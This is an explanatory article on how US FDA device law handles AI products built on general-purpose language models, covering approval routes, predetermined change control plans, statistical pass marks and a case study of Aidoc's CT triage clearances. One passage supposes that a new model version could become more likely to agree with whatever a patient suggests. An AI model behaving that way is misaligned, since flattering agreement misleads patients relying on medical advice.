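# Can medical device approval keep pace with general-purpose AI models?

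## How medical devices are approved

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a medical device of more than minimal risk generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The more harm the device could do to patients, the more evidence the company must supply. Congress set up this system in 1976, when most devices were physical objects, and the same law now governs a good deal of software, including software built on artificial intelligence (AI). The FDA's permission covers a particular product for a stated purpose.

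Suppose three companies build products on the same large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. One sells a scribe that listens to a clinic visit and drafts the doctor's note. Another sells a symptom checker that asks people what is wrong and suggests likely diagnoses. The third sells an insulin adviser that recommends how much insulin people with diabetes should inject. Under current law, the FDA would expect to review the symptom checker and the insulin adviser. It would probably not review the scribe, and it would not review the shared model on its own.

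### When software counts as a device

The reason lies in the legal definition of a device, which the FDA quotes in *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers instruments, machines, implants, test reagents and similar articles, along with their components and accessories. Such an article is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing it. It is also a device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body by some means other than chemical action or metabolism, the means by which drugs work. (A third, rarely decisive, branch takes in articles that official drug compendia recognize.)

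How a product is regulated therefore depends on its *intended use*, the general purpose for which the maker offers it. Regulators determine this purpose objectively, from the product's labels, advertising and design, and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it. An authorized device does not acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that clinicians are using it for something else. *Indications for use* are narrower and name the disease or condition and the patients. For example, the insulin adviser's intended use might be to recommend insulin doses, and its indication adults with type 1 diabetes.

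One product can contain several software functions with different purposes, and the FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online guide for developers, tells them to answer the questions separately for each function. Intended purpose also explains why the FDA does not review the underlying model. The model in the example is a *foundation model*, a large AI model trained on broad data that companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers typically do not create such models for one product and generally do not intend them as devices, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. If a company builds one into a product with a medical purpose, that product may fall under device law.

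The symptom checker and the insulin adviser clearly count as devices. Both analyze an individual patient's information and give that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation, which the FDA's briefing lists among the functions on which the agency focuses its oversight. The scribe is harder to classify. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the device definition, and the FDA treats help with clinical documentation as an administrative use. But a language model can produce false content, so a scribe that should only summarize a visit might add a diagnosis that nobody raised, and it would then be performing a device function. The FDA's January 2026 guidance did not settle how to classify scribes. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), developers still have to assess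 documentation functions one at a time.

Some products meet the definition of a medical device but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements, a policy known as *enforcement discretion*. The policy can cover software that generates health reminders for people with chronic diseases.

Software that is a medical device on its own is called *software as a medical device* (SaMD). In *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, the FDA uses an international regulators' forum's definition of SaMD as software that performs one or more medical purposes without being part of a hardware medical device. A phone app that recommends insulin doses is SaMD, whereas the FDA regulates code that runs inside an insulin pump as part of the pump.

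### Risk classes and the three routes to market

The law sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's main guidance on the most common route to market, gives the statutory tests. Class I devices need only *general controls*, which apply to every class and include registering with the FDA, reporting adverse events and following good manufacturing practice. General controls are not enough for Class II devices, but regulators know enough about these devices to write *special controls*, such as performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. A device belongs in Class III when regulators lack the information to write adequate controls and the device supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

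Most Class I devices, and some in Class II, need no review before sale. Among the rest, the law automatically puts a new device in Class III, the strictest class, unless it is equivalent to a suitable device already on the market. The two lighter review routes allow a device to be placed in a lower class instead.

**510(k) clearance.** The company that submits the device, called the *sponsor*, picks a legally marketed device as its *predicate* and notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling. Reviewers first check that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, then compare the technology. Differences are acceptable if they do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the sponsor's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the device passes, the FDA issues an order finding it *substantially equivalent*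 to the predicate. The sponsor can sell the device only after this order, and the device takes on the predicate's class and requirements.

A 510(k) submission mostly compares a new device with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and backs the comparison with performance tests and sometimes clinical data. The sponsor can rely on the predicate's safety record and needs less new clinical evidence, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* puts the average submission at about 35 pages, with complex ones running past 100. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorized came through this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

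De Novo classification is for devices that carry low or moderate risk but have no predicate, an older device to which they can be compared. The sponsor asks the FDA to create a new classification and must show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. This often takes clinical data. If the FDA agrees, it places the device in Class I or II and sets out any special controls. Competitors can then cite the device as a predicate for later products of the same type, which spares them much of the work the first company did.

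High-risk (Class III) devices generally go through premarket approval (PMA). The sponsor must prove with clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on its similarity to another product.

Sponsors of devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, may be unable to use the 510(k), the easiest of these paths. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA thought that even if a generative device had the same intended use as an older, non-generative predicate, its technology would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which would rule out a 510(k). The agency also expected wholly new uses, such as diagnosis across broad areas of medicine, to need De Novo classification or a PMA. The briefing was a discussion document and is not binding, but by its reasoning the symptom checker would be harder to get authorized than a program that looks for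 one condition on one type of scan.

### When a change needs a new submission

A clearance covers the device that the FDA reviewed. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the sponsor needs a new 510(k) before it makes a major change in the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This includes improvements, so a company that alters its software to make clinical results significantly better will probably need a new clearance.

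The sponsor makes the first judgment itself. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) has a flowchart for the purpose. It begins with two easy exits, for changes that only strengthen cybersecurity and for those that only return the software to its cleared specification. Next the sponsor asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control, or whether it requires a new or modified safeguard against such harm. Last comes the question of whether the change could significantly affect clinical function or performance. If all the answers are reassuring, the sponsor records its reasoning, keeps the file for FDA inspectors, and ships the update. The guidance includes hypothetical cases:

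| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patch that closes a security hole and does nothing else | Keep a record | Cybersecurity only |
| A fix that stops software from cutting short a specimen's barcode | Keep a record | Restores the cleared specification |
| A new measurement on a brain-activity monitor | New 510(k) | An error in the calculation could lead to misdiagnosis |
| A wider limit on how far a surgical robot's instrument may move in a fault before it stops | New 510(k) | Alters a safeguard against significant harm |

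Under the guidance, sponsors must also compare each new version with the device as the FDA last cleared it, so several small changes can together require a new submission. Completely rewriting an algorithm that contributes directly to the device's intended use may require a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same. The guidance predates today's language models, but replacing the model inside the insulin adviser seems at least as large a change as rewriting its algorithm.

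People have disagreed for years about how strictly to read the rule, partly because of the workload it creates. The FDA tried to update its guidance in 2011, but manufacturers objected that the new version would multiply submissions. Congress forced the agency to withdraw it the following year (Sidley, 2017). A sponsor and the FDA can still disagree about what "could significantly affect" covers.

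Similarly, changes to a device with a PMA generally require a supplement to the original approval. For either type of device, a sponsor can now ask the FDA to authorize certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

### Developer, sponsor and deployer

The change rule is written for a company that is about to alter its own device. With a foundation model, a different company may make the alteration. The *model developer* trains and updates the model. The sponsor builds a product on the model, submits that product to the FDA and is responsible for it. A *deployer*, such as a hospital or clinic, uses the product with patients. One company can fill more than one of these roles, but often three separate organizations are involved.

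The FDA has long dealt with a milder version of this split, because device makers often use off-the-shelf software such as operating systems. The agency holds that a device maker gives up control over that software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's performance. The 2024 briefing extends the comparison to foundation models but notes that reviewers may want to know a model's architecture, training methods and data, which the device maker may be unable to get from the developer. A change in the developer's training data could also introduce bias into a finished device, even if the device maker changed nothing.

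Deployers play a smaller role in this process because the sponsor seeks clearance. Yet a tool that works well at one hospital may do worse at another with different patients or record-keeping. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, called for repeated local monitoring after sale to become central to health AI development.

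### Why general-purpose models strain product-by-product review

Older AI devices mostly take structured inputs, such as a scan of a certain type, and return a limited range of answers. Testers can assemble a representative set of cases and measure how often the device is right. A language model accepts whatever the user types, and a slight rewording can change the reply. The FDA acknowledges in its briefing that nobody can reasonably test every input. The replies can also fall outside the intended use. The agency's example is an app that reports known interactions between herbs and drugs, which it would normally leave alone because the risk is low. If the same app were rebuilt with generative AI and too few safeguards, it might direct patients to a different herb and drug combination for treatment.

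Updates create a separate difficulty. The Congressional Research Service describes the American system as one that evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, but foundation models change often, on a schedule set by their developers. Sponsors can lessen the problem by using a *locked* model, which does not change with use. As of November 2024, the FDA had never authorized an AI device with an unlocked model. But a sponsor can keep using a locked version only as long as the developer offers it. Lenz (2026) also points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new verification when a design changes, whereas a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct modification.

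Different companies could build products on the same general-purpose model. One might use it in a program that finds tumors in biopsy images, and another in a chatbot that discusses the pathology report with the patient. For the FDA these are two products with different intended uses, but a flaw in the shared model could affect both. A single update to the model could also affect both, and each sponsor would have to decide separately whether its product needs a new submission.

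American device law currently attaches approval to the application, rather than to the model or the deployer. When the developer in the opening example replaces its model, the makers of the symptom checker and the insulin adviser must both retest their products and may have to return to the FDA. If approval attached to the model, one review could serve many products, but reviewers would be judging a system with no single medical purpose and no defined group of patients. Approval could also attach to a deployer such as a hospital, which knows its patients and can watch how its staff use a tool. But a hospital may not have the expertise to test the tool, and it usually has even less access than the sponsor to information about how the developer built the model.

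## Change control plans: updates approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a sponsor get permission for an update before building it. The sponsor submits the plan with the device. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and it lists each change the sponsor expects to make, the tests for it and the results it must achieve. If the FDA authorizes the device with its plan, the sponsor can later make those changes without a new submission.

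Approving updates in advance looks like the obvious solution for a product built on a foundation model, which its developer may replace several times a year. Whether it works depends on who makes the change and how much of it anyone can describe beforehand.

### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA proposed the idea in April 2019, in a discussion paper on changes to machine-learning software. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the agency at the time called the list of expected changes "SaMD pre-specifications". The FDA asked the public 18 questions in the discussion paper and received a large response. It then held public meetings in 2020 and 2021 and published an action plan in January 2021.

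The first change control plans emerged as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), several years before Congress authorized them. Reviewers were accepting plans before there was a policy, so a company that wanted to know what the FDA would accept had to look at the plans it had already accepted.

Congress acted on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, takes up about a page and covers devices of every kind, with or without AI. A sponsor needs no new 510(k), and no supplement to a premarket approval, for a change that is consistent with an authorized plan. The law attaches conditions:

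- The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A sponsor therefore cannot get a weak device authorized on the promise that a later update will fix it.
- A device that came through the 510(k) route must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.
- Only the version that the FDA originally reviewed can serve as a predicate for other devices. A competitor cannot base its own 510(k) on a version that the sponsor has since updated under its plan.

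Section 515C does not mention De Novo devices. The FDA authorizes change control plans for these devices under its general De Novo powers, and expects to write requirements for the plans into the devices' special controls.

Detailed instructions took longer. The agency published a draft for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on December 4, 2024, nearly two years after the statute and more than five and a half years after the discussion paper. The FDA's 2025 version, issued in August, keeps the same basic structure. A parallel document for devices in general, the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), came out as a draft. The agency was still adding explanatory material in the fall of 2026. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates from its device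 center, has an October 20 entry for hypothetical case examples of plans for novel devices.

A foundation model can go through many versions in the time it took to write these rules. But the early plans show that the FDA can authorize something new, one device at a time, before it has a general policy.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a *description of modifications*. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the sponsor can test. The sponsor should say how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the changes, and whether every customer will get the same version. If a hospital will receive a version adjusted to its own patients, for instance, the plan should explain what local conditions justify the difference.

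Next comes the *modification protocol*, the working part of the plan, which has four components:

1. Data management covers where new data will come from, who decides the correct answer for each case, and how the company will keep test cases away from the people and programs that train the model.
2. Retraining practices cover which parts of the software may change, by what method, and what triggers the work. A trigger might be a certain quantity of new data or a drift in the data over time.
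3. Performance evaluation sets the study design, the statistical tests and the pass marks. The sponsor compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
4. Update procedures cover installation, notices to users, monitoring after release and, where it applies, a way to return devices to an earlier version.

Comparing each version with the original device guards against gradual decline. If the sponsor compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates could each lose a little accuracy within the permitted margin and add up to a large loss.

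The last part, the *impact assessment*, describes the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the planned tests control the risks. Those risks include bias against particular groups of patients. The FDA also recommends a table that links each change to its methods, so a reviewer can quickly see whether any change lacks a test.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA describes three broad types of change that may suit a plan. The first is an improvement in measured performance, usually from retraining on new data of the same kind. The second is a change in the inputs the software accepts, such as adding images from more scanner models. The third is a limited change in how the device is used, such as tuning it for a patient group that its indications already covered but for which the company previously had too little data.

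By law, every change in a plan must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA generally expects changes to stay within the narrower indications for use too, because reviewers find it hard to judge in advance whether a device will be safe for a new condition or population. *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, made the same point at a conference. Manufacturers had asked for more flexibility, and according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the final guidance gave them a little by sometimes letting a plan cover a change in indications that merely names another compatible device.

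Hypothetical cases in the FDA's guidance show where the agency draws the line:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change needing a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that cuts false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming that the software can also predict instability before it begins |
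| Software that analyzes photos of skin lesions for primary care providers | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
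| Software that flags X-rays showing misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Flagging collapsed lungs as well |

In the feeding-tube case, the company trains the new function on the same image database, and the function is as accurate as the original one. The company still needs a new submission because nobody at the FDA has considered what happens when this software misses a collapsed lung.

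Plans can in principle cover software that updates itself, and the FDA suggests that sponsors limit the range of automatic changes. The law firm King & Spalding doubts that this helps much. Its *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) points out that the sponsor must still verify and validate the entire device after each modification, which is a serious obstacle for a model that learns continuously from its patients, though devices with locked models avoid it.

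### Telling users, and departing from the plan

Under the guidance, the sponsor should use a device's labeling to tell users that the device contains machine learning and has an authorized plan, so they know that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the sponsor should revise the labeling to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The labeling should leave out planned changes not yet made, since users might think they were already in place. The FDA also recommends that the public summary of each authorization describe the planned changes, the tests and the criteria for passing them, excluding trade secrets.

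Most of this is advice, because FDA guidance does not bind companies. But section 515C lets the agency require that a plan include particular labeling, performance standards, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

A sponsor may decide not to use its plan, or may file an ordinary submission instead, but it cannot follow the plan loosely. If an update fails its tests, the sponsor records the failure and does not release the update. It can test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself, as a faulty test computer might be. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA added this qualification in the final guidance.

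A sponsor probably needs a new submission before it ships a significant change outside the plan, or makes a listed change by a method other than the one in the plan. Without that submission, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales or seize the product. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission, so a sponsor cannot simply lower a pass mark after seeing the results.

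### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical product screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and its sponsor plans to retrain the software every year. The plan requires the sponsor to test each new version's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly flags, on 400 photographs from people who have the disease. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 90%.

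The confidence interval matters because 400 people are only a sample. A version that catches 91% of them might catch 89% of all patients. The plan uses the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, in which *p* is the share detected, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96:

lower bound = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Cases detected | Sensitivity in the test | Lower bound | Result |
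|---|---|---|---|
| 372 of 400 | 93.0% | 90.1% | May ship |
| 371 of 400 | 92.8% | 89.8% | May not ship |
| 366 of 400 | 91.5% | 88.4% | May not ship |
| 3,660 of 4,000 | 91.5% | 90.6% | Would pass in a larger test |

The update that detects 366 of the 400 cases scores above 90% but still fails. It may well be good enough, but 400 cases are too few to show it. With ten times as many cases, the same percentage would pass. A sponsor that expects only small improvements therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test set when it writes the plan.

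Under this rule, a version whose true sensitivity is only 90% has about a one-in-40 chance of passing. A version at 93% passes slightly more than half the time, and one at 95% passes about 97% of the time. But if a sponsor tried ten different versions that were all truly at 90%, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passed would be more than one in five. Reusing the same 400 cases creates a different risk, that developers will gradually tune the software to those cases.

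A real plan would also need a limit on false alarms, because software that flagged every photograph would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. It would probably need separate checks for different patient groups and camera types too.

A published update to Fibresolve followed much the same logic. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and the FDA authorized it with a change control plan through the De Novo route. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse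 for subgroups of patients.

### Few devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43, or 5.4%, had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives their breakdown of what was reported about the 43 plans:

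| Element reported | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

An element missing from the public record may still be in the sponsor's plan, since the FDA sees more than it publishes. But a hospital reading that record could not always find out how the sponsor would test or announce an update. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% on notices in the software and 30% on direct messages to customers, with some using several methods. A clinician who does not reread the instructions could miss an update announced only there.

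A second count found plans to be more common. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%) had plans. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, four were in neurology and three in anesthesiology. This result is hard to reconcile with the first. Both counts of plans could be right if 2024 accounted for about two-thirds of the three-year total, and an earlier tally in Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* did show a marked rise that year. But the studies evidently counted different sets of devices, and the published figures do not explain the difference. In both counts, at least five devices in six had no plan.

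Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. The work of preparing a plan is a plausible one. Ropes & Gray's lawyers note that this work is substantial and comes up front, and that it was not yet clear whether sponsors would get updates out any faster. They also worry that the FDA's practice of settling important questions in private meetings with each company could produce inconsistent advice and put some sponsors off. The need to predict changes may be another barrier. Paulsen advised sponsors to include only changes that would require a new submission and to give enough detail for reviewers to be confident in them (Al-Faruque, 2025, *PCCPs*), so a company that does not know what it will want to change in two years has little to put in a plan.

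### When the model belongs to someone else

In each of the FDA's hypothetical cases, the company that holds the device's authorization also retrains the model. The sponsors of the insulin adviser and symptom checker described earlier, however, rent a language model from its developer.

Suppose the developer of the model behind the insulin adviser announces that it will replace the model in 90 days. The sponsor cannot complete the data and retraining components of a modification protocol in the usual way, because the developer chose the training data and method and may not disclose them. The sponsor also cannot be sure that its test cases are new to the model. If they came from a public collection, the developer may have trained the model on them, which would inflate the results.

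The insulin adviser's sponsor can still test the new language model, but the old one will disappear on day 90 even if the new one fails. The retinal software's sponsor, by contrast, could keep selling the old version when its update detected only 366 cases. If the new model fails, the insulin adviser's sponsor may not ship the new version under its plan, and it will soon have no authorized version to sell. It could file a 510(k), but the 90-day notice period would use up all the time it had, and it would be seeking clearance for a model that had just failed the sponsor's own tests.

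Contracts can reduce this risk. A developer might promise to keep a version available for several years, or to give enough notice for testing. A sponsor can also run its own copy of a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public, so that nobody can take the old version away. Without such an arrangement, the developer might change the model without the sponsor noticing, and the sponsor would then be selling an altered device it had not tested. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how sponsors could detect and respond to updates by their suppliers.

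Listing the changes in advance is also difficult for a general model. Retraining the retinal software on more photographs is one change with a fairly predictable effect. A new version of a general model may be better at arithmetic, worse at detecting that a patient has mixed up two kinds of insulin, and more likely to agree with whatever the patient suggests. The sponsor learns of these differences only after the new model arrives, and the developer may not know about them either. An impact assessment that treats each modification separately makes little sense when they all arrive in a single update.

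A plan entry such as "Replace the model with the developer's next version" hardly describes the change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, warns that a plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement". The EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

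The intended use can also shift. In the FDA's hypothetical case of the intensive-care software, the company retrains a model that recognizes instability and finds that it can now predict it. General models gain unplanned abilities like this much more often. If the symptom checker's new model is also good at recommending treatments, the sponsor cannot add that function as an update under the plan. It must either make a new submission to offer the function or keep the product to its authorized purpose and test that the restrictions hold.

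Users can also find new uses for a model that hasn't changed. A patient might ask the insulin adviser about chest pain. Such questions do not by themselves change the product's intended use. But the plan sets pass marks only for insulin doses, so an update could pass every test and still make the answers about chest pain more dangerous.

### Specifying the test instead of the model

A plan can answer part of this objection by specifying the tests that a replacement model must pass, without specifying the model itself. The sponsor of the insulin adviser would set out a fixed set of patient cases, the acceptable range of doses for each, a maximum rate of dangerous errors, and checks that the product refuses questions outside its purpose. Any new model that passed could go into the product, even if the sponsor did not know how the developer had trained it.

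The FDA's examples give this some support. The plan for the skin-lesion software sets a minimum camera specification and a minimum software performance, and the company can add any phone that meets both, including one that nobody had designed when the FDA reviewed the plan. The agency also says in its guidance that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. It has cleared UpDoc, a conversational agent that calculates doses, with its own change control plan.

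A language model is much harder to specify than a camera, though. Only a few qualities matter in a camera, and they can be measured, but a model can fail in ways the sponsor did not think to test. The reply is therefore most convincing for a narrow product such as the insulin adviser, whose final output is a number. Clinicians can say for each test case which numbers are safe. If ordinary software checks every dose against fixed limits before the patient sees it, the new model's errors can do less damage.

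The symptom checker has to recognize many diseases. Suppose its plan covers only 20 and applies the retinal software's rule to each, requiring 400 positive cases and a lower bound of at least 90% for sensitivity. Testing would take 8,000 positive cases. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% for every disease would pass each test about 97% of the time, but it would pass all 20 only slightly more than half the time if the results are independent. The sponsor could lower the pass marks or average across diseases, but an average might hide a decline in detecting heart attacks if the model had become better at detecting hay fever.

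Clinicians can grade a model's answers in a few hundred conversations, but repeating this for every new model is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change control plans calls for justified reference standards and protected test data but sets no thresholds for validating such a judge. The paper proposes that a sponsor who uses an AI judge to select an update under an authorized plan should also document an independent clinical evaluation of the change.

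## Aidoc: one model cleared finding by finding

Aidoc, a medical imaging company in Tel Aviv, has put a foundation model into hospitals under the ordinary device rules. It trained the model, CARE (Clinical AI Reasoning Engine), on a large body of clinical data and adapts it to look for different conditions. The FDA has cleared several CARE-based products for particular conditions, and in January 2026 it cleared one that covers 11 at once. Because Aidoc is both the model developer and the device sponsor, no outside supplier can withdraw the model.

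### From one finding to eleven

The products are triage tools. Radiologists often read scans in the order they arrive, so a patient with a bleeding spleen may wait behind routine exams. Aidoc's software checks each CT scan (a detailed three-dimensional X-ray) soon after it is taken and alerts a radiologist if it detects a possible urgent abnormality, or *finding*. The alert includes a low-quality preview marked as unsuitable for diagnosis. The radiologist still reads the full scan, and other patients' scans keep their places in the queue.

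Aidoc introduced CARE in stages, beginning with its existing rib fracture tool, which it retrained with CARE as a starting layer. The FDA cleared the new version in December 2024, according to *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a survey by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared. In May 2025 the agency cleared a new version of Aidoc's tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In both cases Aidoc changed the model but not the finding the tool detects.

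For the 11-finding device, Aidoc did the reverse. It named the aortic dissection tool as the predicate and argued that both devices had the same intended use because they alert radiologists to urgent findings. Both also contained a locked algorithm *fine-tuned* (trained further for a specific task) from a foundation model. Aidoc's argument required only that each finding be urgent, even if, like appendicitis, it has little in common with a torn aorta. Aidoc therefore never had to defend a new type of model and a new list of findings in the same comparison.

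A hospital could not have learned from the FDA's 2025 public summary of the aortic dissection tool that the tool now used a different kind of model. Aidoc, which wrote the summary, described the software as an AI algorithm "with database of images" and did not mention a foundation model. It disclosed the connection seven months later, when it needed to show that the tool and a newer device were similar. FDA reviewers see much more than the public summary. Innolitics, which sells advice on such submissions, found only two 510(k) summaries that used the term "foundation model" by May 2026, both Aidoc's. It thinks companies choose familiar language to make equivalence easier to show.

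### The evidence for each finding

In the FDA's 2026 summary of the 11-finding device, Aidoc reports a retrospective study of 1,769 scans from six American sites. Three senior radiologists decided what each scan showed. The scans came from different times or hospitals than the training data, and Aidoc kept them away from its developers. Aidoc tested the device on each finding separately, using 280 cases per finding, about half of which had the condition. It used many scans in more than one test.

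The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random scan with the finding than to a random scan without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Aidoc set a target of more than 0.95, and the results ran from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to just under 1 for spleen injury. Sensitivity and specificity each had to exceed 80%:

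| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon) | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Intestinal ischemia (lost blood supply) or gas in the bowel wall | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 97.9% | 99.3% |
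| Spleen injury | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Pelvic fracture | 96.5% | 96.4% |

These results are strong but not very precise, because each finding had about 140 positive cases. For kidney stones, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 88.9% to 97.2%. The study also tested the software alone, so it could not show whether patients got treatment sooner. Alerts took 45 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds for the predicate, but the difference hardly matters when a scan may wait for hours.

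The clearance covers triage for these 11 findings in adults, so Aidoc needed a new submission to cover others. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a second device for collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fracture or dislocation. Each finding again had its own 280 cases. Large aortic aneurysm went through review again even though Aidoc already had a cleared tool for it.

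The 11-finding device has no change control plan, according to the database record in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Another Aidoc triage tool, cleared in November 2025, has one, according to the database entry *K253265 BriefCase-Triage*. A plan for the 11-finding device would have needed tests and pass marks for each finding, which may be why Aidoc did not include one. The company can keep improving CARE in its laboratory because the cleared device contains a locked copy. But without a plan, putting a better version into the device may require a new 510(k), and a single change could affect all 11 findings.

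### What Aidoc gained from reuse and bundling

A conventional imaging algorithm needs many labeled examples of each condition, but a model that has already learned what organs and common abnormalities look like needs fewer. *Aidoc secures FDA clearance for AI-powered rib fracture detection* (Shryock, 2025) reports that foundation models like CARE cut development from years to weeks. That figure presumably comes from the company and covers only building the software, since collecting and labeling test cases also takes time.

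Aidoc also saved by *bundling*, or putting many indications into one submission. The FDA's *Bundling Multiple Devices or Multiple Indications in a Single Submission* (2007) allows this when reviewers can handle the indications efficiently together. It suggests asking whether the indications are similar, whether the data are similar and whether one review group can do most of the work. Abdominal findings on CT scans fit these criteria well. The guidance recommends separate submissions for indications that belong to different medical specialties, and so to different review divisions. It suggests the same for a use the FDA has not cleared before, partly because that use will probably need clinical data.

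A bundle of more than ten findings was unusual. In September 2025 the FDA gave Aidoc's device a *breakthrough designation*, which offers priority review and more contact with reviewers for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. Aidoc said the designation allowed the FDA to review all the findings in parallel within one submission. In November 2025, while that review was under way, the FDA cleared another multi-finding device, from Aidoc's rival a2z Radiology AI, which flags seven findings on abdominal scans.

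Review of the 11 findings took 112 days and cost one user fee. The aortic dissection tool had taken 24 days for one finding, but it was an update to an existing tool, so the comparison makes bundling look somewhat better than it is. Aidoc also reduced the number of scans it needed by sharing them between tests. Eleven tests of 280 cases would need 3,080 scans without overlap, and Aidoc used 43% fewer.

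Under the bundling guidance, however, each indication must meet the same requirements as if it had been submitted alone. Aidoc used one model for 11 findings, but it still had to supply results for each one, and reviewers had to check them.

Medicare also ties its payment to the product, and one billing code covers all the findings. According to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* (2026), hospitals can claim up to $137.53 extra in fiscal 2027 for an eligible inpatient case in which they use the device. That is 65% of the device's average cost.

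### How false alerts add up

Aidoc advertises a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% for the 11 findings, which agrees with the table after rounding. At that specificity the software wrongly flags two of every 100 scans that lack a given finding, but it checks each scan for 11 findings, and every check is another chance to be wrong. If the errors were independent, the share of scans with none of the findings that would still raise at least one flag is

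1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

or about one in five. With the 11 actual specificities from the study, the answer is 24%.

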